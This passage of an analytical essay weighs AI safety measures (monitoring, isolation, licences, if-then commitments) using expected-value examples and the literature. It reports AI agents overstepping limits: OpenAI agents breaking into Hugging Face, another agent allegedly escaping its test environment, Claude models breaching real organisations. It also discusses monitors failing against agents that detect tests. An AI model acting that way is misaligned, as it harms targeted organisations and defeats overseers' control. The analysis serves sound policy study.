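Ordinary precautions could have made a large difference. OpenAI noticed the unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the last recovered action and three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. The behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. A heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that safeguards the company already used on its public products would have detected the agents'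 conduct as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had working safeguards but had not applied them to its research systems. This is the company's own judgement, and the outside review cannot provide a full account because OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI says it has since isolated its tests more strictly, restricted agents' internet access, tightened control over model weights and increased monitoring, including of the models' written reasoning. It has also centralised its incident response and paused some training. In a lawsuit filed on 16 November, California alleges that, despite these measures, another agent escaped its test environment during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the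 training run continued for two hours until people intervened.

The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. It cites incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, a library of shared software and Australian government websites. No court has tested these allegations, and IBTimes UK warns that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to fix the problem, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation it can prove.

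*AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026) mentions reports from Anthropic and Meta of problems similar to OpenAI's. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that, by Anthropic's account, its Claude models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up wrongly, and that harmful software from one model had run on 15 systems. Checking the test settings carefully might have prevented all of this.

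### What the incidents are evidence of

None of these agents was a superintelligence. Even if superintelligence were impossible, Hugging Face would still have had intruders in its systems, and other companies that could be targets would still want OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely.

But the same incidents may also change how likely unfriendly AI seems. The size of the change should depend on how much more likely such incidents are if the larger danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a sceptic starts by giving unfriendly AI a 5% probability and thinks the July break-in was twice as likely if the danger is real. The odds move from 5:95 to 10:95, and the probability rises to about 9.5%. If the break-in was equally likely either way, the probability should stay at 5%.

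A sceptic has good reasons to keep the ratio close to one. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could break into software and had reduced their safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence about how AI agents behave in general. The damage was also limited, and people got the situation under control.

Other details favour a higher ratio. According to the argument for risk from unfriendly AI, a capable system will seek useful means to almost any goal, including means that its developers never wanted it to use. Katja Grace objected that advanced systems might work through trained reflexes, without searching for new ways to get a result. The July agents did search for new ways, for days, and they organised themselves to do it. Their behaviour weakens this objection, though it is little evidence about whether a much more capable system would have goals that people couldn't correct.

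In a September essay, Amodei warned that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents behaving in this way could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The July incident is much better evidence that agents can behave this way than that they will soon be capable of such an attack. His scenario doesn't require a superintelligence, and it would be a catastrophe that people survive. Preventing it would justify far more spending than the damage at Hugging Face does.

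People can also mistake ordinary failures for the work of a superintelligence. After a series of failures in November at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The organisations that have given a cause named a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and IBTimes UK found no evidence of an attack. Good incident reports also help here, because they let people count the real cases and discard the others.

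A sceptic can therefore accept the precautions on ordinary grounds, but one who accepts them because of the July break-in can't treat the break-in as irrelevant to the larger question without giving a reason. Likewise, if ordinary losses already justify a safeguard, someone who believes in the larger risk shouldn't take a company's adoption of it as a sign that the company shares that belief.

### Which measures depend on the larger risk

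The table sorts common measures by what would be left of their value if a misaligned superintelligence were impossible.

| Measure | Value without the larger risk | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating and monitoring agents | Prevents break-ins and costly faults | Worthwhile on ordinary grounds |
| Training for intended behaviour | Makes systems more useful | Worthwhile on ordinary grounds |
| Testing for abilities that criminals could misuse | Reveals the danger before release | Worthwhile on ordinary grounds |
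| Restricting access to risky functions | Makes misuse harder | Worthwhile on ordinary grounds |
| Reporting incidents | Helps others avoid the same fault | Worthwhile on ordinary grounds |
| Securing model weights | Protects trade secrets and prevents some misuse | Partly dependent on the larger risk |
| Testing whether a model can improve itself | Helps a company plan its research | Partly dependent on the larger risk |
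| Research on supervising more capable systems | Helps people check work they couldn't do | Partly dependent on the larger risk |
| Research on how models work inside | Helps to find faults and bias | Partly dependent on the larger risk |
| A long pause in development | Gives society time to adapt | Partly dependent on the larger risk |
| Designing a prison for a superintelligence | Almost none | Pointless without the larger risk |
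| A ban on building superintelligence | None as a precaution against misalignment | Pointless without the larger risk |

Isolation and monitoring are the easiest measures to justify on ordinary business grounds, because a company that runs hundreds of agents needs to know what they are doing, just as a bank needs to know where its money is. Training for intended behaviour makes commercial sense because customers prefer a system that does what they asked. Companies would do much of this training even if nobody called it safety, so advocates shouldn't count all of its value as a benefit of safety policy.

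Tests for dangerous abilities are worthwhile when they reveal that a model could help a thief or a terrorist. In one common method, called red-teaming, testers pose as malicious users and try to get harmful results. Restrictions on access build on these tests, but they can also hinder defenders. Wolf said that safety limits prevented Hugging Face from using several closed models to analyse the July attack, so it had to switch to an open model that it could adapt. Restrictions that exempt vetted defenders would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of this problem.

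Reporting a fault takes little effort and is valuable because other companies' systems may have the same fault, and they can check for it. Kasirzadeh recommends a confidential database of near misses, like the one airlines use. Companies might fear embarrassment or lawsuits, but that is mainly a reason to keep reports confidential rather than withhold them.

Whether security for model weights pays without a misaligned superintelligence depends on how much of it a company buys. Suppose a company would lose £200 million if a competitor stole its model, and ordinary security at £2 million a year lowers the annual chance of theft from 5% to 1%. That saves an expected £8 million a year, so it is worth buying. Protection against a foreign intelligence service might cost another £20 million a year and lower the chance from 1% to 0.5%, which saves only £1 million. The extra protection needs another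 justification, such as the danger that a hostile state would misuse the model, which requires no superintelligence, or that a superintelligent model would copy itself and escape.

Likewise, a modest version of most measures in the table is worthwhile for ordinary reasons, and the size of the larger risk determines how much further to go. A firm might review a sample of its agents' actions each week to catch ordinary faults, but it would want to review every action as it happens if it were worried about a system clever enough to hide its intentions.

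Tests of whether a model can improve itself have some commercial use, because they help a laboratory learn which research tasks it can hand over to AI. But few companies would set a safety threshold for this ability unless they feared losing control of the resulting model.

Researchers who work on supervising more capable systems study how people can judge work they couldn't do themselves. In one proposal, called debate, an AI system defends its answer against challenges from a second system, and a person decides which system won. The person may be able to spot a failed defence without knowing enough to have produced the answer. Researchers can already test such methods on a model that knows more than its supervisor but less than an expert, who then checks whether the supervisor got good work out of the model. These methods would be useful today to an official who has to assess engineering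 advice, because the system only has to know more than the official does. The most ambitious version, intended for a system that outthinks every expert, has no use unless somebody builds such a system.

Research on the inner workings of models also has some value without a misaligned superintelligence. Knowing why a model rejected a loan application helps a bank find errors and unfair treatment, although the bank could often find these problems more cheaply by testing the model on sample applications. Looking for signs that a model is secretly planning against its developers is more valuable if models capable of such deception are a real prospect.

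A long pause in AI development is the hardest measure to judge. A short pause, in which a company repairs a known fault, is justified for the same reason as closing a lift for repairs. A worldwide pause lasting years would also have benefits without unfriendly AI, since it would give workers time to retrain and governments time to write laws. But these benefits would have to outweigh years of delayed medicines and products, and there are cheaper ways to retrain workers. Without the risk of unfriendly AI, a long pause would probably not be worthwhile.

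Theoretical research on how to contain a malevolent superintelligence has little value beyond its mathematical or philosophical interest if no such thing can exist. Research on preventing a system from interfering with its own shutdown would still be useful, because every industrial robot needs a working stop button.

A ban on building superintelligence looks like the clearest case of a measure that is worthwhile only if there is a real risk of a misaligned superintelligence. The ban would prevent nothing if nobody could build one, and it would do harm if people could build one that reliably shared human interests, because everyone would lose its help. Someone could also support a ban because a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be dangerous even though it was aligned with its owner's wishes. The ban's place in the table reflects only its use as a precaution against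 misalignment.

### The human frailty argument

If so many measures pay for themselves, perhaps nobody needs to spend much on the extreme risk in particular. Ordinary measures might take care of both. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find this idea in newspapers and interviews and call it the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean ordinary human limitations, including ignorance, carelessness and selfishness, in organisations as well as in individuals. They set it out in steps, which in simpler words are these:

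1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the existential risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the existential risk in this way.
4. People already have other reasons to spend money on reducing these frailties.
5. If 3 and 4 are both true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
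6. Therefore, there is little need for such spending.

The incidents of 2026 strongly support step 4. Anthropic misconfigured its tests and OpenAI overlooked warnings, and both companies had ordinary reasons to do better. Step 1 is less secure. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and act sensibly, but whose results become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender of step 1 can answer that failing to foresee the combination is itself a frailty. But if every bad outcome counts as frailty, step 1 is true of any technology and no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

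The argument depends mostly on its last premise, step 5, which goes from "people can reduce the risk this way" to "there is little need to do anything else". This doesn't follow, because a reduced risk may still be large. The firm in the earlier example would lose £1 billion if an AI system got out of control, and the £2 million monitoring system would prevent one such loss in ten. If ordinary measures have already cut the risk from 6% to 3%, the monitoring is still worth £3 million and the firm should buy it. If they have cut the risk from 3% to 1.5%, the monitoring is worth only £1.5 million and the firm shouldn't buy it. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on the size of the remaining risk, and the argument contains no estimate of that.

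Ordinary measures might also leave most of the extreme risk in place. A company that buys safeguards to prevent everyday losses will stop buying them once those losses are small. Its monitoring may work well against an agent that makes clumsy mistakes but fail against one that understands how it is being monitored. In reply to a similar worry, Kasirzadeh argues that safety engineering has always grown step by step, as when early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict rules over decades of learning from failures. This is a fair reason to expect some of today's measures to help later. But aviation improved through repeated failures, and Swoboda and colleagues note that people may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

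The argument also overlooks that people may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter. A laboratory that thinks only about ordinary faults will check whether its agents make mistakes, but it may not think to check whether they behave differently when they detect a test. Someone has to imagine that failure before it can go on an ordinary checklist. This research costs little compared with a national programme, so a defender of the argument could accept it and still oppose large spending. To oppose the research as well, the defender would need to show that a laboratory can't afford to work on both ordinary failures and extreme scenarios.

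The argument is still useful to someone who thinks unfriendly AI is unlikely. They can support isolation, monitoring and incident reports because these measures prevent ordinary losses, treat any protection against a superintelligence as a bonus, and decline to fund much more. This position is consistent and probably common.

This plan relies on people becoming less careless, though. Uber's managers could review their drivers but seldom did, and OpenAI failed to act on warnings about its own agents. Swoboda and colleagues add that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If experts can be that wrong about the danger, a plan that depends on people noticing their own mistakes in time also needs some protection for when they don't.

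## When safety measures do more harm than good

The precondition claim implies only that needless precautions waste effort, but some also do damage. A false alarm that grounded every aeroplane for a month, for example, would strand patients and ruin businesses. Some people who believe unfriendly AI is a real risk also fear that safety measures could increase it.

### The cost of delay

If unfriendly AI is impossible, the greatest harm from slowing AI down is probably the loss of the good it would have done in the meantime. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, uses the term "AI accelerationism" for the view of people who worry most about this loss, such as the investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen. They fear that excessive caution and regulation will delay or prevent a much better future.

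Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for what AI might give them. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a fixed chance that everyone dies. Using it for longer is worthwhile as long as

growth rate ÷ annual risk > value of a year of life.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption, and puts it at six for Americans today. People should use the AI if the growth rate divided by the annual risk is greater than that value. With 10% growth, a 1% risk gives a ratio of 10, so they should use it. A 2% risk gives a ratio of 5, so they should shut it down at once. The break-even risk is 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year.

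A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so even those who start using the AI should eventually stop. If the annual risk of extinction is 1% and halving a person's consumption doubles the value they place on an extra dollar, people in the model use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If halving consumption instead quadruples that value, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

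In Jones's second model, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Value of an extra dollar after consumption halves | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 4 times as high | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
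| 8 times as high | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live well gain little from more money. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and people have a 1% chance of dying each year, so a lifetime is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years of life today. If AI halves mortality to 0.5%, a lifetime is worth 1 ÷ 0.015 = 67 years. Trading a certain 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile if that chance is above 75%, so people should accept a risk of up to 25% for the health gains alone. Jones (2025) explains in his slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that a person can die from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters.

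Each figure in the table is also the break-even probability for a permanent ban on advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should oppose the ban in every case. Someone who puts it at 10% should support the ban in the lower two rows if AI would only make people richer, but not if it would also halve mortality.

A delay does much less harm than a ban. On Jones's figures, each year without the AI gives everyone an extra 0.5% chance of dying, which in the United States means about 1.7 million deaths. Leaving economic growth aside, a year's delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point. If AI poses no risk of extinction, the delay causes those deaths for no benefit. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research reduces the risk, an option his model leaves out.

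The model assumes, rather than predicts, that AI would halve mortality. Medical systems much less capable than a superintelligence might also provide many of the health gains, in which case a ban on superintelligence would cause fewer deaths than the model implies. The model also gives strange results when it puts more weight on the future. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no health gains, the acceptable risk in the middle row falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because so many later generations would live longer. Few people would accept a 91% risk on their descendants' behalf, which is a good reason not to rely on the model in extreme cases.

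### Refusals and licences

Some safeguards impose small costs on each user that add up across millions of people. Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests and only 1% of harmless ones, and that one request in 100,000 is dangerous. Out of ten million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones, but also about 100,000 harmless ones, perhaps from nurses asking about overdoses or novelists asking about poisons. If each wrongly refused user loses £1 of time, the filter costs about £1,000 for every dangerous request it blocks. That is cheap if one in 1,000 of those dangerous requests would have led to a death, but expensive if none would have led to any harm.

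Licences can do harm on a larger scale if they allow only a few firms to build powerful models, because those firms then face less competition and gain influence over everyone who depends on them. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) recommend licences for risky models but accept that restricting access to large computing clusters could raise concerns about concentrated power.

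Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this objection further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think that if it does, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. Restricting who may have the technology, for example, could leave thousands of products relying on a handful of models, and a flaw in one model can then affect them all. They therefore prefer policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, over such restrictions.

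The argument that safety measures can do more harm than good applies much more to licences and bans than to monitoring or incident reports, which help society recover. It also depends on the extreme risk being small. Suppose each company that builds a superintelligence has a 1% chance of losing control of it. With ten companies, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%, but with three it is only 3%. A licensing rule that kept the number at three would then be very valuable. If there were no risk of losing control, the rule would mainly protect those three companies from competition.

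### Does talk of extinction distract people?

One participant in the 2014 thread said that film-like scenarios take resources away from other safety work, and many people now say the same of warnings about extinction. Häggström describes a quarrel between researchers in "AI ethics", who study present harms such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy, and researchers in "AI safety", by which he mainly means work on existential risk. Meredith Whittaker, on the ethics side, called that risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström, who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, found that requests for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics.

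More attention to extinction doesn't necessarily reduce attention to other harms. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a year on the dangers of AI, 20 of them about extinction. If the number about extinction rises to 50 and the total stays fixed, articles about other harms fall from 80 to 50. But if concern about extinction makes editors more interested in AI generally, and the total also rises to 150, articles about other harms increase to 100.

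The evidence so far suggests that concern about AI safety increases support for AI ethics. Häggström cites a study of the months after two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide publicity in spring 2023. AI ethics seems to have gained attention and resources over the rest of that year, though the release of new AI models could also explain this. He also cites an experiment in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics.

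*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest test. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, stressed its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then answered questions about their concerns. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout. According to the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes called the existential threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so any bias she had was probably against this result.

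These experiments are good evidence that warnings about extinction don't make the public forget about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about how the warnings affect budgets and laws. A person answering a survey can worry about two dangers at once, but a minister with time for one bill has to choose. A survey of the public also can't show whether spending on safety research caused the cuts to other teams that Lazar and Nelson complained about.

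People who want more precautions against extinction may also do better by talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages described these harms.

Even if the distraction argument is wrong about public opinion, money spent only on preventing extinction can't be spent on other work. Häggström accepts that the case for moving the money would be strong if the risk of extinction were not real, but he thinks the risk is real and that critics seldom explain why they dismiss it.

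### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, assume instead that AI does threaten humanity's existence, and argue that safety measures may be dangerous for that reason. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't stop her from falling. A fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

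Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Certain failure. AI will at some point have a serious safety failure, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
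4. Common decency. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

Together these premises imply that we should not adopt safety measures. Only the first premise requires certainty. There might be pillows or spikes under the climber, so a high fall could turn out better than a low one. But as long as higher falls are worse on average, she still shouldn't get the chalk.

The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels, so Cappelen and colleagues have no objection to it. Their argument probably doesn't apply to a rule that keeps a warehouse robot away from people either, unless the rule encourages someone to build a much more powerful robot.

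A numerical example shows how much depends on the premise of certain failure. Suppose that without a safeguard, an AI system fails early and does 10 units of damage. With the safeguard, it fails later, when it is more powerful, and does 100 units. If both failures are certain, the safeguard adds 90 units of damage. Now relax the first premise, so that with the safeguard the late failure happens only with probability q. The safeguard is then worth having if

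100 × q < 10,

which means that q has to be below 10%. A safeguard that prevents the late failure four times out of five would still do net harm, because the expected damage would be 20 units instead of 10. The argument can therefore survive considerable doubt about its first premise. But the threshold depends on how much worse the late failure is. If it does 20 units of damage, the safeguard is worth having whenever q is below 50%.

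### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the premise that safety measures are certain to fail. They have to claim that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because safeguards that only make disasters rarer also give AI more time to become powerful before the next one.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can reliably prevent disaster, for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, which limits its reliability. Using great power safely also requires precision, since almost any careless use does damage. Finally, people might use AI to improve their safeguards, but even if its power to protect and its power to harm stayed roughly equal, the power to harm would sometimes get ahead, and a brief lapse could be disastrous.

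Whether failure is certain depends on how quickly the yearly risk falls. If it stays at 10%, the chance of a failure within 50 years is above 99%. If it starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is about 19%. In the numerical example, that is too high for the safeguard to be worth having, so the optimists' case depends on very rapid progress or a smaller difference between early and late failures. If human error keeps the risk from ever falling below 0.1% a year, failure is certain in the long run, but it could easily take centuries, and the benefits of AI during that time might outweigh the eventual damage.

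Mitigators accept that AI will fail but want to limit the harm, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation runs into the same problems, because people also have to build and operate the safeguards, and undoing damage is often harder than preventing it. They add that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before a failure. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage, but an even chance of failure in year one or year nine does (1 + 81) ÷ 2 = 41 units on average.

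They concede, though, that if someone fixed handles to the rock, the climber would be less likely to fall and could also grab a handle on the way down. She might climb higher and still be safer. Many AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. Isolating an agent from the internet makes a break-in less likely and limits what the agent can reach if something goes wrong. If such a safeguard cuts the late damage in the example from 100 units to 30, it is worth having whenever q is below 33%.

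Holists say it is a mistake to look only at the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it means that the first attack to succeed is much bigger, but you should obviously still do it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the later disasters from AI aren't certain, unlike the later attacks in the example. Losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, and an AI that seems safe might attract more investment and bring the final disaster closer.

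Other holists think the benefits of AI could outweigh even a terrible failure, or that a worse first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues consider the first view a dangerous gamble. They answer the second by applying their argument to each later round of AI development, but admit they have no conclusive reply to someone who thinks a bad enough first failure would make people give up developing AI for good.

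The holists are right that what happens after an early failure matters. Suppose people carry on after the early failure in the example, and a late failure that does 100 units of damage follows with probability r. The expected damage without the safeguard is then 10 + 100r, so the safeguard is worth having if q is below 10% + r. If r is 30%, the threshold rises to 40%. The climber argument is therefore strong only if small disasters make people stop or become much more careful. The break-in at Hugging Face was far too small to count as a failure in the paper's sense, but according to California, another OpenAI agent escaped two months later despite tighter safeguards, which isn't encouraging.

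The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raises related doubts in a reply to another paper by Cappelen and Hawthorne, written with Simon Goldstein. They suggested that an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees about reflection, but points out that some risks build up without warning accidents. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from each other, so the system's growing weakness didn't lead to stricter rules. The accident would also have to be bad enough to cause a ban but not bad enough to end humanity. And a regulator who left safeguards weak in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims as a mere means to protect everyone else.

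### Alignment work that backfires

A safety measure can also increase the danger by making AI more useful. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on human ratings. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very popular product. That popularity helped start an expensive race to build more powerful systems.

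Guest and colleagues describe how safety measures can do more harm than good. A better-behaved system earns more money, which its developer can spend on building the next one, and the system can also help with the research for it. They think safety researchers' accidental discoveries about how to build more capable systems probably matter less, since so many people are already looking for such discoveries on purpose.

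Partial success can be particularly dangerous, a problem Guest and colleagues call the "dangerous valley". To use invented figures, suppose releasing a system would earn its developer £1 billion and be worth another £1 billion to customers. A catastrophe would cost the world £100 billion, but the developer can lose at most £10 billion before going bankrupt.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | World's expected loss | What happens |
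|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | £2 billion | £20 billion | The developer holds the system back |
| 5% | £0.5 billion | £5 billion | The developer releases it, and the world loses more than it gains |
| 1% | £0.1 billion | £1 billion | The developer releases it, and the world gains more than it loses |

Safety work that lowers the chance of harm from 20% to 5% makes the system safer but leaves the world worse off, because the developer then releases a system it would otherwise have held back. Further work that lowers the chance below 2% would solve the problem, as would a regulator with the power to block the release or a law that made the developer pay for more of the damage.

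Safety work may also give people false confidence. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because Microsoft hadn't trained its Bing chatbot better, since the chatbot's bad behavior in public did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. This is close to the climber argument, except that they don't recommend leaving safeguards out. They want outside auditors to check how safe systems really are, and developers to keep the ability to withdraw a system after release.

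The owner of an AI system may also be the danger, as when a superintelligence obeys a dictator. Training a dictator's system to follow his wishes more reliably makes it a better tool for surveillance and repression. The monitoring and shutdown controls that protect people from a misaligned system don't help, because the dictator controls them. Guest and colleagues would try to keep such owners from getting powerful systems, for example by restricting access to computing power and protecting model weights from theft.

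They remain confident that people can manage these problems well enough for alignment work to do much more good than harm. Nielsen is far less hopeful, and believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he hopes he is wrong. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give to anyone who had it, and that teaching some systems to refuse harmful requests does little about this when other people can build systems that don't refuse. He would rather strengthen institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

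Nielsen's example shows that alignment work can speed up AI development, but it doesn't show by how much. Without that work, chatbots might have become popular a year or two later with worse safeguards. His argument is strongest against work that companies would pay for anyway because it improves their products, and much weaker against outside audits or research on detecting deception, which add less to a product's appeal.

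### When only stopping would help

Yudkowsky and Soares think no one can make a superintelligence safe with anything like present techniques, so the only effective precaution is not to build one. El Louadi's critical study *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) traces their case to an older chain of claims that machines will rapidly improve themselves, become superintelligent and be lethally misaligned. Someone who rejects any of these claims has no reason to accept that only stopping would help.

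Yudkowsky and Soares agree that failure is certain, or nearly so, but they don't want to let AI fail early. They think the first failure of a superintelligence would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

Even on this pessimistic view, research on safeguards could help, but it could also do harm by making a ban less likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments will ban superintelligence, and a 99% chance that it kills everyone if they don't. The overall chance of extinction is 0.8 × 0.99, or about 79%. A research programme that lowered the 99% to 97% would help if the chance of a ban stayed the same. But if it reassured governments enough to lower the chance of a ban from 20% to 15%, the chance of extinction would rise to 0.85 × 0.97, or about 82%.

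The same loss of political support does less harm if safeguards work better. Suppose the chance of extinction without a ban is 20%, and the programme halves it. Even if the chance of a ban again falls from 20% to 15%, the overall chance of extinction drops from 16% to 8.5%. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism could therefore oppose a research programme that people with more faith in safeguards should support.

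## Measures that wait for evidence

In most of the calculations so far, people must accept or reject a safeguard based on what they know today. Often they can postpone that choice, spend a little to learn more, and adopt the expensive safeguard only if the evidence justifies it. The bomb disposal officer can't see into the suitcase, but she may be able to X-ray it. The X-ray is worthwhile only because she doesn't know what the case contains, so a safety measure can be valuable even while no one knows whether the danger exists.

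Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Someone who takes a job in a new town might rent a flat for a year before buying a house there. They lose the rent if they stay, but avoid selling a house at a loss if they decide to leave. The option value is how much better off they can expect to be if they rent first than if they decide for good today.

### If-then commitments

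In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes a way to use option value in AI safety. An if-then commitment is a promise to adopt a costly safeguard once specified evidence of danger appears. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must not release it or continue developing it until certain safeguards are in place.

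Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire, and his main example is the ability to guide a malicious person without expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model could do this would have to stop users from getting such help and keep the model's weights safe from terrorists. If it couldn't do both, it should not release the model or even store it. A developer whose models are nowhere near the tripwire has to do little more than run the tests, so people can support the commitment without agreeing that the danger is close.

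Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is difficult. Researchers cannot run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to make a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. They can set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024, such as answering questions about biology, were quick but easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore suggests making the safeguards compulsory when a model comes near the tripwire, before it gets there.

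### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a danger would cause a loss of 100 if it were real. A full safety protocol costs 10 and would prevent 80 of that loss. If p is the probability that the danger is real, adopting the protocol at once is worth

80p − 10.

The developer could instead spend 0.5 on monitoring and adopt the protocol only if an alarm sounds. If the danger is real, monitoring detects it in time with a probability of 0.7, and the developer then gains 80 − 10 = 70. If the danger isn't real, there is still a 10% chance of a false alarm, which wastes 10 on the protocol. Waiting is therefore worth

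0.7 × 70 × p − 0.1 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.5 = 50p − 1.5.

| Probability that the danger is real | Adopt at once | Wait and monitor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.2 | −1.0 | Do neither |
| 10% | −2.0 | 3.5 | Wait and monitor |
| 20% | 6.0 | 8.5 | Wait and monitor |
| 50% | 30.0 | 23.5 | Adopt at once |

Below 3%, neither waiting nor acting at once is worthwhile. Waiting is best from 3% to about 28%, and acting at once is best above that. At 20%, waiting is worth 8.5 and acting at once is worth 6, so the option value is 2.5. At 10%, the option value is 3.5, because a developer who had to make a permanent decision immediately would reject the protocol and get nothing.

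The alarm is useful even though it is often wrong. If the starting probability of danger is 10%, there is a 7% chance of a true alarm and a 9% chance of a false one, so more than half of all alarms would be false. But an alarm still raises the probability of danger to 44%, far above the 12.5% at which the protocol becomes worthwhile. Without an alarm, the probability falls to about 3.6%.

A buffer like the one Karnofsky suggests makes both timely detection and false alarms more likely. Suppose a more sensitive trigger raises the chance of timely detection from 70% to 90% and the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 30%. Waiting with this trigger is then worth 66p − 3.5, which is more than waiting with the original trigger only if p is above 12.5%. People who think the danger is more likely should therefore want a more sensitive trigger.

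### When the alarm comes too late

The case for waiting depends mostly on the chance of detecting the danger in time. The next table varies that chance and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of timely detection | Waiting pays above | Acting at once is better above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3% | 53% |
| 70% | 3.0% | 28% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 19% |
| 30% | 6.8% | 15% |
| 10% | Waiting is never best | 12.5% |

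As detection gets worse, the range in which waiting is best shrinks from both ends, and it disappears when the chance of timely detection falls below about 16%. Poor monitoring also gives little reassurance. If p is 20% and the monitor catches a real danger only 30% of the time, hearing no alarm lowers the probability only to about 16%. The developer should then adopt the protocol whether or not the alarm sounds, so the money spent on monitoring is wasted.

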